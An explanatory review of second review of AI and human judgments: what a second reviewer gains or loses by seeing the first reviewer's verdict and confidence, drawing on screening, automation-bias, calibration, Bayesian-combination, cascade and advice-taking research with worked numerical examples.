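# Second reviewers who see the first reviewer's confidence: effects on human oversight of AI outputs

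## How a second review works and what the second reviewer may see

An AI fact-checker marks the sentence "The town bridge opened in 1931" as "false, 95% confident", and a person must then confirm or overturn that verdict. This is a second review. The first reviewer, here the AI, judges a case, and the second reviewer then judges the same case and may change the answer. Either reviewer can be a person or a machine. In breast-cancer screening in England, both are people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which an AI first rated the accuracy of sentences written by a language model, and people then rated the sentences on which the AI was less sure.

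The person checking the bridge sentence could start with the sentence alone or with the AI's answer also on the screen. The answer may include information the person lacks, such as the contents of a newspaper archive that only the AI has searched. It may also be wrong, and someone who has just read "false, 95% confident" may look less hard for the mistake. The net effect depends on exactly what the person sees and what their task is.

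A verdict is the answer itself ("false"). Confidence is the reviewer's stated probability that the verdict is right, so the AI's 95% confidence implies a one-in-twenty chance that the bridge opened in 1931. A second review is blinded if the second reviewer sees neither the verdict nor the confidence, and informed if they see either or both.

### From the first verdict to the final decision

The process starts with the first verdict. The system that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into its factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and then rates the sentence. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with a faulty format and took the most common rating as the verdict. The AI's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave that rating, so 95% confidence in "false" means that 19 in 20 of those runs rated the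 sentence false. This share measures how consistent the model's ratings are. Before treating it as a probability of being right, Jain and colleagues had to compare it with reliable answers from careful human raters, and the match was fairly good.

The second reviewer may then see some of the first review or none of it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in the English screening programme. Two people, whom radiologists call readers, each examine a woman's mammograms and record whether she should come back for further tests. If the first reader has chosen blind reporting, the software covers that reader's opinion with the word "Entered". The second reader can still change the setting during the session or look for the opinion in the paper notes, although Cooper and colleagues think few have the time.

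The second reviewer then judges the case. If the two verdicts agree, the decision is usually final. If they disagree, the case may go to arbitration, where a third reviewer or a group decides. Of the 46 English centres in the trial that supplied the data, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group of two or more. Some centres also arbitrated cases in which both readers wanted to recall the woman, to limit recalls. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes two readers with an arbiter as the European standard, while a single reader is the norm in the United States.

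A review of AI outputs can omit the third stage, arbitration, and let the person's answer replace the AI's as the final decision. Where there is arbitration, disagreement usually triggers it, so when a second reviewer goes along with a wrong verdict, the case usually does not reach the arbitrators who might have corrected it. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this happens in screening when the second reviewer can see the first opinion.

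### Three jobs

"Second reviewer" can mean three different jobs.

The person in the bridge case may be there to make the final decision. If so, only the accuracy of the final answers matters, regardless of whether the person or the AI found the decisive fact. If the AI has found a page that settles the date, the person should see it.

The person may instead give an independent vote for someone else to combine with other votes. Jain and colleagues had 475 people rate sentences without the AI's help, with about five and a half ratings per sentence. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority verdict 80.6%. A gain like this depends on people making different mistakes. If they had all first read the same wrong verdict from the AI, more of their mistakes would probably have fallen on the same sentences, and a majority vote cannot correct that. Two reviewers are conditionally independent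 when, given the true answer, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. Showing them the AI's verdict puts this independence at risk. It can also lead to double counting, because whoever combines the votes may add the AI's verdict to a human vote that already reflects it.

The second reviewer's remaining job is to catch the first reviewer's errors, and agreeing with correct verdicts does not count toward it. Success is measured by the catch rate, which is the share of the first reviewer's errors that the second reviewer corrects or flags. This has to be weighed against the number of false overturns, in which the second reviewer changes a correct verdict to a wrong one.

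The same display can help with one of these jobs and harm another. An experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, shows this. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a computer, keeping a symbol on target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students that the aid was not fully reliable but that the gauges and the map always were.

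Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67% of all 100 events, compared with 83.68% for students without it. But on the six events that the aid missed, their accuracy was only 65%, compared with 97% for students without it. (The report also gives a mean of 2.44 misses in six, which would put the figure nearer 59%.) They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. An employer who wanted the most events handled correctly should therefore have provided the aid, unless it mattered more that people notice the aid's failures.

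The effect may not be as large for a fact-checker who has one sentence on the screen and time to think, because the students had to do a tracking task at the same time. The aid also gave instructions without stating any confidence, so the experiment didn't test whether showing "60% sure" beside a wrong instruction would have led more students to check the gauges.

### Errors, confidence and reliance in small numbers

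Accuracy over all cases is a poor guide to how well someone catches errors. Berlin (2014), in *Radiologic errors, past, present and future*, repeats an example from L. Henry Garland, a radiologist who began publishing on his profession's mistakes in 1949. In the example, 10 of 100 X-ray films show disease. A reader misses three of the 10 and wrongly reports disease in two of the other 90, so the reader is right on 95% of the films but misses 30% of those that show disease.

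Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the reader finds, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases the reader correctly passes, here 88 of 90, or about 98%. Garland's point was that this reader's error rate can be described as 5% or 30%, depending on whether one counts errors among all the films or only among the diseased ones. A second reviewer who agrees with all of this reader's verdicts will be right on 95 of the 100 films but have a catch rate of zero.

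Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. If an AI gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence and about 95 are right, it is calibrated at that level; if only 80 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration is a property of the whole batch. If the AI is calibrated, the person with the bridge sentence has good reason to expect few mistakes among such verdicts, but can't tell from that whether this verdict is one of them.

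Over-reliance means following a first verdict that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Suppose an AI judges 100 statements and gets 80 right. A second reviewer who can see the verdicts accepts 12 of the 20 wrong ones and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. The over-reliance rate is 12 in 20, or 60%, and the under-reliance rate is 8 in 80, or 10%. The reviewer catches the other 8 wrong verdicts, a catch rate of 40%. The 8 false overturns cancel these 8 catches. The reviewer has changed 16 verdicts, but the final answers are right in 80 cases, the same as the AI alone.

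The reviewer would have made some of those 12 mistakes without seeing the AI's verdict. If the same reviewer, blinded, would have got 9 of the 20 wrong, the display accounts for only three. A rate of over-reliance is therefore hard to interpret when the experiment had no blinded group. Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance by whether people do worse with the AI's help than without it on the cases that the AI got wrong. Their measure of under-reliance has no such correction and counts every wrong answer that a person gives when the AI was right.

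### What the first reviewer can pass on

The main options, for the bridge sentence, look like this:

| What passes to the second reviewer | What the person sees besides the sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No further information |
| The verdict | "False" |
| The verdict and the confidence | "False, 95% confident" |
| An explanation | "A local newspaper reports the opening in 1934, so the date is wrong" |
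| Evidence only | A link to the newspaper and a quotation from it, with no conclusion |

Real systems mix these. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on people who decide with AI help, sorts what a system can offer into predictions (called verdicts here), information about a prediction, information about the model, and other features such as the workflow. Confidence and explanations of particular cases are both information about a prediction. The survey calls predictions the most natural form of help, but also mentions that a system might withhold them to leave as much of the decision as possible to the person.

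Jain and colleagues separated the options more finely than most studies do. They compared unaided rating with nine forms of assistance. Eight showed different selections from the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The ninth showed two complete arguments side by side, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Confidence, when shown, was given as a word and a rounded number, such as "low (65%)".

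An explanation is harder to separate from a verdict than the table suggests. The sentence about the newspaper reveals the verdict even without the word "false". *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) describes an "explanation only" design that avoids this, in which the system shows the features of a case that most influenced its recommendation but not the recommendation itself. This suits a loan application with a dozen fields better than a sentence about a bridge, where the decisive feature is likely to be the answer.

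Showing the person the AI's evidence without its verdict or confidence counts as a blinded second review under the definition above. The AI still influences the person, because it chose which pages to quote. If the newspaper was reporting the reopening of the bridge after repairs, the quotation will mislead the person much as it misled the AI. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that the quoted text was certain to come from the web page but could still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. Even so, the quotation gives the person a source to check, which a confidence figure such as "95%" does not do on its own.

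### Where the worry comes from

Concern about visible verdicts is older than AI review, and it grew up separately in two fields.

M. J. Smith introduced the term "alliterative error" to radiology in a 1967 book on error and variation in diagnosis. It means that one radiologist repeats another's mistake, much as neighbouring words in alliteration repeat the same opening sound. According to Cooper and colleagues, Smith thought this might happen because the later reader sees the earlier result before deciding and then tends to take the same position. Berlin adds that radiologists can also repeat their own mistakes after reading their old reports. He considers such errors "not uncommon" but says that nobody knows their extent with certainty.

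*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports a classification of 1,269 errors that doctors at a US Army medical centre discussed at case conferences over eight years. Colleagues later attributed 6% of these errors to uncritical reliance on a previous report. The figure covers only known errors and leaves out cases in which an earlier report helped a radiologist get the answer right, so it does not show whether radiologists would do better without the earlier report.

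The other field is the study of automated aids, much of it in aviation. Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA Ames, used the term "automation bias" for two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite what their other instruments show. In fact-checking, a person who accepts the AI's verdict of "false" on a true sentence makes a commission error, and a person who passes a false sentence because the AI raised no flag makes an omission error. Omission errors are easy to overlook when designing a review because the screen shows no verdict to distrust.

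Later writers use the term "automation bias" more loosely. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and they treat it as a reason to doubt that a person "in the loop" keeps an AI under control. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, argues that automation bias overlaps with complacency and that attention is central to both.

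Both traditions developed around verdicts that the reviewer could see, with no probability attached. The screening software shows or hides an opinion on recall, and Skitka's aid gave instructions. Studies that show the second reviewer a verdict are still more common than studies that vary the confidence. The distinction matters for the bridge case, where the person sees both. An experiment that compares a blinded group with a group that sees "false, 95% confident" cannot separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the confidence. To separate them, researchers have to show everyone the verdict and only some people the confidence.

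*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020) directly tested the effect of showing people the AI's confidence, in two experiments where people and the AI performed about equally well on their own. Seeing the AI's confidence helped people match their trust to its reliability, but this alone did not improve their decisions. According to the paper, improvement may also depend on whether the person has enough knowledge that the AI lacks.

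## What an ideal second reviewer gains from the first reviewer's confidence

If seeing an AI's confidence doesn't help people do better, they may be using it badly, or it may add little to what they already know. To tell these explanations apart, researchers ask how well an ideal reviewer, who weighs each piece of information correctly, would do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats this reviewer's expected score as the highest that a real participant in an experiment can expect to reach. The ideal reviewer knows how often each reviewer is right and how their mistakes are related, but real reviewers seldom know either.

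### Combining two opinions

The calculation is easier in odds than in percentages. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. A verdict's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the reviewer gives that verdict when it is right as when it is wrong. If a reviewer answers "false" to 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 4.

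For two reviewers who agree, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × first reviewer's likelihood ratio × second reviewer's likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone has looked at the case, and the posterior odds are the odds given both verdicts. If the second reviewer disagrees, we divide by that reviewer's ratio instead of multiplying. The calculation assumes that the reviewers are conditionally independent.

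*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which could not justify a risky treatment, but two flags raise it to 83.1%, which might.

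A stated confidence usually already includes the prior, so it is easy to count the prior twice when combining two of them. Based on their own flags, the doctor and the AI would each put the probability of disease at 6.5%. Multiplying their odds would count the rarity of the disease twice and give a probability of about half a percent. Dividing the product by the prior odds once corrects this and brings the probability back to 83.1%. When a claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so no correction is needed and 95% confidence is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 19.

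### A worked example

Suppose an AI and then a person check 200 claims, half of them true. The person alone is right 80% of the time. The AI is 60% confident in its answers on 100 of the claims and 95% confident on the other 100. Its confidence is calibrated, so it is right on 60 of the first hundred and 95 of the second, or 77.5% overall, slightly worse than the person. At each confidence level, the two make their mistakes independently.

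A blinded person gets 160 claims right.

If the person sees the AI's verdicts without the confidence, the score stays at 160. The person knows only that the AI is right 77.5% of the time, or odds of about 3.4 to 1, while the odds that their own judgement is right are 4 to 1. When the two disagree, the person's answer is still a little more likely to be right (54%), so an ideal reviewer never switches. The verdict does affect how sure the person should be, because when the two agree, their answer is right 93% of the time.

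Adding the AI's confidence raises the score to 175. When the AI is 60% confident, its odds of being right are 1.5 to 1, weaker than the person's 4 to 1, so the person should keep their own answer. At 95%, the AI's odds are 19 to 1, so the person should adopt its verdict even when they disagree.

| What the person sees | Right out of 100 at 60% confidence | Right out of 100 at 95% confidence | Overall accuracy |
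|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| The verdict | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| The verdict and calibrated confidence | 80 | 95 | 87.5% |
| The verdict, always labelled 95%, and the person trusts the label | 60 | 95 | 77.5% |

The gain comes entirely from knowing when to defer. An AI that was 75% confident on half the claims and 80% confident on the rest would also be right 77.5% of the time, but deferring to it would not improve this person's answers, because it would never be more reliable than they are.

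In the last row, the AI's verdicts are the same but the confidence label is bad. The person follows every verdict and ends up with the AI's own accuracy, 2.5 points lower than if they had been blinded. An ideal reviewer who knew that the label was the same on every claim would ignore it and stay at 80%. Experiments would have to show whether real people notice when the confidence is wrong.

The example probably overstates the gain, because claims that are hard for the AI are probably hard for the person too. If the person were right on 70% of the claims where the AI is unsure and on 90% of the others, they would still average 80% alone, but using the AI's confidence would raise that to 82.5% at best. The gain would shrink from 7.5 points to 2.5, so a designer needs to know how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence.

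### Why information cannot hurt an ideal reviewer

The ideal reviewer never falls below 80% in these cases because, whatever appears on the screen, they choose the answer most likely to be right. The answer they would have given blinded is always one of the options, so on average they do at least as well as they would by sticking to it. They do better only if something they might see would change their answer. The AI's bare verdict never would, so it didn't improve the score in the example.

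The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, since printed as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Good's version covers facts learned with certainty. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to uncertain information, such as a half-legible date in an old newspaper.

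The theorem is about averages, and following the AI will sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. It also assumes that seeing the AI's verdict does not reduce the evidence the reviewer gathers, so it does not apply to a person who reads "false, 95% confident" and then skips a search they would otherwise have made.

A person who misjudges what an AI's answer is worth can do worse after seeing it. Amin and colleagues prove, for squared error and similar ways of scoring a probability, that the benefit of seeing the answer equals what an ideal reviewer would gain from it minus what the actual reviewer loses by using it imperfectly. The ideal reviewer's gain is never negative, but the actual reviewer's loss can be larger. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found this kind of loss in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People who saw confident, calibrated AI assessments were less accurate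 than the AI alone, mostly because they overrated their own information.

### What the gain costs in missed errors

So far the person's job has been to get the final answer right. If their job is instead to catch the AI's errors, the same information makes them worse at it.

Of the 100 claims on which the AI is 95% confident, it is wrong on five. A blinded person disagrees with four of the five wrong verdicts and 19 of the 95 correct ones. An ideal informed person recognizes that when they disagree with one of these verdicts, the odds are still 19 to 4 that the AI is right, so they accept all 100 and flag none of the errors.

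On the other 100 claims, where the AI is 60% confident, blinded and informed reviewers behave alike because both trust their own judgement. Each catches 32 of the AI's 40 errors and wrongly overturns 12 of its 60 correct verdicts. Over the whole batch, the blinded reviewer catches 36 of 45 errors and makes 31 false overturns, while the informed reviewer catches 32 and makes 12. The informed reviewer therefore misses four more errors but makes 19 fewer false overturns, so 15 more of the final verdicts are correct.

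It may be a poor one for someone auditing the AI, since all four lost catches are mistakes the AI made with high confidence. An auditor who relied on the informed person's objections would find no errors among the 95% verdicts and might conclude that there were none.

If the blinded person's 23 disagreements with the AI at 95% confidence go to an arbitrator who is always right, 99 of the 100 final answers will be correct, compared with 95 if everyone accepts the AI's verdict. The AI and the person already agree on 76 correct answers, so the arbitrator must settle more than 19 of the 23 disputes correctly to beat accepting the AI's verdict every time. Another independent person with 80% accuracy would not be good enough, because even if they sided with the first person, the odds would still be 19 to 16 that the AI was right. Arbitrating these cases is worthwhile only if the arbitrator has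 more time, skill or evidence than the second reviewer had, and if finding four errors justifies 23 extra reviews.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose an editor reads the two reviews of the bridge claim. The AI's is "false, 95% confident" and the person's is "I agree".

If the person was blinded, the editor can multiply the AI's 19 by the person's 4 and get odds of 76 to 1, a probability of 98.7%. This matches the batch above, in which the blinded person agreed with 77 of the 100 verdicts and 76 of those were right.

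An ideal second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's confidence would agree with any verdict given at 95% confidence, whatever they thought of the claim themselves. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the verdict is correct stays at 95%. An editor who treats the agreement as independent evidence will put that probability at 98.7% and expect about one error in 100 such claims, when there are five.

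The AI's opinion can still be counted twice if the editor asks the person for a probability. An informed person whose own reading matched the AI's would correctly report 98.7%, which already includes the AI's 95%. If the editor then combined the two figures, the result would be more than 99.9%. The editor could divide the person's odds of 76 to 1 by the AI's 19 to 1 to recover the 4 to 1 that the person contributed, but this works only if the person combined the two opinions correctly.

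Hiding the AI's verdict from the person keeps it from influencing theirs, but both may still rely on the same evidence. Suppose the AI gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence, five of them wrong, and both reviewers used the same newspaper archive. The person repeats four of the AI's five mistakes and wrongly disputes 16 of its correct verdicts. They are still right on 80 of the 100 claims, but they catch only one error, and their agreement raises the probability that the AI is right only from 95% to 95.2%.

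Amin and colleagues build a model around this kind of overlap. The person and the AI each see some of a common stock of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person in the model knows how accurate both parties are but wrongly treats their opinions as independent. Suppose the person has ten equally informative clues and the AI has five, four of which are among the person's ten. Someone who recognised the overlap would add the one new clue, and their average squared error would fall by 9%. Someone who didn't would count four clues twice, and their error would rise by about 2%. (These figures ignore any prior knowledge.)

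An AI with something new to offer can therefore still make a person's decisions worse. In the model, low overlap makes even this imperfect person better off with the AI. At intermediate overlap, the AI does harm unless it is sufficiently strong, in which case it helps. At high overlap, the person should either decide alone or leave the decision to the AI. The model is purely theoretical, and measuring the overlap would be the hard part in practice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the information in human decisions that the AI has not used, and the reverse.

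Even when reviewers are calibrated, combining their judgments reliably requires knowing how their mistakes are related. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules that turn the reviewers' calibrated probabilities into a final verdict, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. They prove that any such rule, unless it always defers to the same reviewer, will in some situations be less accurate than the worst reviewer alone. The only exception is a rule that follows one reviewer except when another is completely certain, because a calibrated reviewer who is completely certain is never wrong.

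The reason is that 95% confidence is an average over all the verdicts with that label, including those the other reviewer agrees with. Suppose a person disputes only six of the AI's 100 verdicts at 95% confidence and is right about five of them. The AI is right about only one of those six, so the person should overrule it on them, yet both could still be calibrated over all their work. The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how often such situations occur. According to Peng and colleagues, the methods that reliably combine opinions either use independent reviewers or learn from data how the reviewers behave together. The 87.5% in the worked example depended on the assumption that the reviewers were independent at each confidence level.

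### Cascades

When more than two reviewers work in sequence, things can go wrong even without the editor's mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that even reviewers who reason perfectly can all settle on the same wrong answer. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice no longer depends on their own information. One of the paper's examples is a journal referee who learns that another journal has rejected the manuscript. That rejection is a reason to think less of the manuscript, and a third referee who hears of two rejections has an even stronger reason.

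In their simplest model, each person privately gets a hint that is right with the same probability, sees what everyone before them decided, and then decides. Suppose hints are right 80% of the time, so each one carries odds of 4 to 1. The first person follows their hint. If the second person's hint points the other way, the two hints cancel and the second person tosses a coin. Now suppose the first two people have both said "false". The first verdict carries odds of 4 to 1, but the second carries only 1.5 to 1 because it might have come from a coin toss. Together they give odds of 6 to 1, which outweigh the third person's hint at 4 to 1. The third person therefore says "false" whatever their hint was, and the fourth, who learns nothing from the third, does the same.

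When each person is right 80% of the time, the line ends in a wrong cascade about 14% of the time, and adding more people to the end does not help. A majority vote of 11 people who decided separately would be wrong about 1% of the time. Both groups have the information to get the answer right, but in a cascade, what the later people know never reaches anyone else.

Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier decisions with people who also see the hints behind them. When the hints are visible, each person adds to a common pool even if they go along with the majority, and enough contrary hints will eventually reverse a mistake. This is a reason for a chain of reviewers to record what each one found separately from what they decided. A reviewer who accepts "false, 95% confident" could still note that their own reading pointed to "true".

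Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little information. In the model, one better-informed person or a new piece of public evidence can break them. A skilled arbitrator could therefore break a cascade in a review system, provided the case gets that far. But a cascade can start as early as the second reviewer, as it does in the worked example, where the ideal informed reviewer accepts every verdict at 95% confidence whatever their own view.

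### Confidence that fits the person's own

The ideal reviewer in the worked example could follow the simple rule of going along with the AI when it was confident enough. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that such rules can fail even if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez start from the idea that a reasonable person would not become less willing to answer "true" when either they or the AI became more confident that a claim is true. They call a way of deciding with this property monotone, and prove that in some situations every monotone way of deciding is worse than the best possible one.

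The table below gives numbers for a small example from their proof. The AI shows its probability that a claim is true, so 40% means it rates the claim as more likely false than true. Each of the six cells with a percentage covers a sixth of the claims and gives the share of those claims that are true.

| Person's own confidence that the claim is true | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
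|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | no claims | no claims |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no claims |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is calibrated, since 40%, 50% and 80% of the claims in the three columns are true. The person's confidence is sensible too, since the share of true claims rises with it, from 20% to 50% to 60%. But among the claims to which the AI gives 50%, most are true when the person has medium confidence and most are false when the person has high confidence. To get most of these right, the person would have to answer "true" when moderately confident and "false" when very confident.

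Someone who knew the whole table could do that and be right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the best monotone reviewer and 60% for the person or the AI alone. So the AI's confidence still helps in this example, and an ideal reviewer loses nothing. But no one could work out the odd pattern from the two confidences alone, and a person who came across it would have good reason to distrust it.

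Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if the real chance that a claim is true never falls when neither confidence falls. If the two are perfectly aligned, some monotone way of deciding is the best one. A system can align the two by calibrating its confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence, a technique called multicalibration. For a moderately confident person in the table, it would then display 20% or 80% where it used to display 40% or 50%. The person has to state their confidence first, and the system needs a record of how both reviewers did on similar claims.

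The example is contrived because it was built for a proof. To see whether misalignment occurs in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people in the United States, who gave their own confidence, saw the AI's and then revised theirs. The four tasks were to date paintings, detect sarcasm, recognise cities and guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The cities task was the best aligned, and the only one in which people with the AI outperformed the AI alone. On the income task, which was the worst aligned, people with the AI scored 79.9% and the AI alone 80.0% on a measure of how well they separated positive cases from negative ones. Because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways, the results cannot establish that alignment made the difference, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise treating their conclusions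 with caution.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later tested the idea directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They saw 21 of the cards, gave a guess and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their answer. Three groups of about 100 people had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards each group saw. Players in the worst-aligned group tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's figure implied, and too many when it had less.

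Players whose first guess was not the pile's majority colour switched to it more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. That is a large difference, but the groups differed in how the cards they saw were biased as well as in the AI confidence they saw.

A fourth group, which offers a cleaner comparison, saw the same kind of biased cards as the worst-aligned group, but with an AI confidence that the researchers had recalibrated to fit players' own. This group chose the majority colour about 2 points more often than the worst-aligned group. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer recalibration. They also report in their appendix that the best monotone strategy would have scored almost the same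 in every group, so the limit in their theorem cannot explain most of the 15-point difference. Players in the worst-aligned group may instead have found it harder to tell when the AI was worth following.

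## How reviewers weigh another's confidence, and what a wrong confidence does

The card players could only keep their guess or switch to the other colour. When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards someone else's opinion. Psychologists measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

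Suppose a person guesses that the town bridge opened in 1920, sees an AI's estimate of 1940 and settles on 1926. They moved 6 of the 20 years toward the AI's estimate, so the weight they gave its advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

A verdict such as "false" has no halfway point, so researchers usually count how often people switch when the advice contradicts them. Probabilities do fit the formula, but the ideal weight can be well above the 0.5 that comes from averaging the two probabilities. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, and an AI independently reports "false, 95% confident". A person who was already 60% sure it was false should multiply odds of 1.5 and 19 and end up at 96.6%, which is a weight of 1.05. A person who gave "false" only a 20% chance should end up at 82.6%, a weight of 0.83.

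### Whose answer comes first

Some experiments find that people discount advice, staying too close to their own answer. Others find anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have just seen. The experiments differ in whether people judge before they see the advice, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

The person who moved from 1920 to 1926 started from their own answer. If they had seen the AI's 1940 before forming a view, they might have thought it a little late for a bridge of that style and settled on 1934. If the two opinions deserve equal weight, the best answer is 1930, so in both cases the person stays too close to the answer they started from.

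Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call an experiment sequential if people judge before seeing the advice and concurrent if they see it from the start. Most recent experiments on AI assistance are sequential, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022). A sequential experiment is easier to analyse because it records people's answers before they see the advice. In a concurrent one, researchers have to compare people with and without the advice, or infer their reliance from a statistical model, as Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues did.

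This preference probably biases the literature towards findings of discounting. When people who have already committed to an answer give an AI too little weight, that doesn't show that a fact-checker who sees "false, 95% confident" beside a claim before judging it will do the same.

Strong anchoring isn't inevitable in a concurrent review either. In the 2022 experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, 132 people sorted blurred pictures into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". On three-quarters of the pictures, they could see the AI's verdict and confidence from the start, with darker green showing higher confidence. They did better with the AI's help than without it, even when their AI was less accurate than people. They also came close to an upper limit that counts a picture as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right.

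Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that there was no automation bias. Their test for it compares participants with someone who always accepts the AI's answer, so it would miss a milder tendency to go along with the AI. The conditions also made good judgement easier. Most people are good at recognising bears, and participants had to state their own confidence each time and learned the right answer after every picture. A fact-checker may have none of these advantages.

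### Confident colleagues

People tend to treat a confident adviser as an accurate one, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. The tendency is strongest when people have no clear information about the adviser's accuracy, according to work by Sah, Moore and MacCoun cited in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026). It is reasonable and does little harm if confident people are usually right more often.

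Sharing confidence can make two people more accurate together than either is alone. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which pairs of people judged which of two brief displays contained an odd target. Each person decided alone, and if their answers differed, they talked until they agreed on one. Pairs with similar eyesight for the task did better than their better member alone, even when nobody told them which answers were right. Pairs with very different eyesight did worse than their better member alone.

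A simple model explains both results. Each person gets a noisy impression of the displays, and their sensitivity, s, is higher when the noise is lower. What they can convey to each other is how strong the impression feels relative to their own usual noise. If the pair adds up these two feelings and goes with the total, their joint sensitivity is

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The pair's sensitivity is the sum of the members' sensitivities divided by √2, because adding two impressions also adds their noise. If the members' sensitivities are 1 and 0.8, the pair reaches 1.27, which is better than either alone. If they are 1 and 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, and the better member should have ignored the other. The pair outperforms its better member only when the weaker member is more than about 41% as sensitive as the stronger.

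An ideal pair would reach √(s₁² + s₂²), which is 1.28 for the well-matched pair and 1.04 for the mismatched one. The weaker member can therefore always contribute something, as the theorem about free information requires. The mismatched pair does worse than it could because it gives "fairly sure" the same weight from either member, even though the phrase carries more evidence when the sharper observer says it.

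Working together may make people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which pairs' average confidence converged, whether or not their accuracy was similar. This does little harm when two reviewers are equally accurate, and it may help them understand each other. If one is much more accurate, convergence hides the difference that should decide whose judgment they follow.

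Koriat (2012) showed that the benefit doesn't depend on conversation. He formed pairs on paper, took the answer of whoever was more confident, and found that this also beat the better member. But on questions that most people get wrong, the more confident member was more likely to be wrong, and this rule did worse than the better member. For example, many people are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while someone who says Canberra may be less sure. Koriat argues that a person's confidence reflects how widely others would share the answer, which is usually a good guide to whether it is right.

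An AI's confidence can have the same weakness. If that confidence measures agreement among repeated runs, as in Jain and colleagues' system, a mistake the model makes on nearly every run will come with high confidence.

In both experiments, people judged alone before anyone compared confidence. The results are evidence about how to settle disagreements, but not about how seeing a colleague's confident verdict before judging affects a second reviewer.

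### The gap between the two confidences

People compare an AI's confidence with their own, as they do with a colleague's. Tejeda and colleagues found that reliance depends on the gap between the two, and that people are most likely to take the AI's advice when its confidence is high and their own is low. Someone who is 60% sure that the bridge claim is true will probably yield to "false, 95% confident", but someone who is 90% sure probably won't yield to "false, 60% confident".

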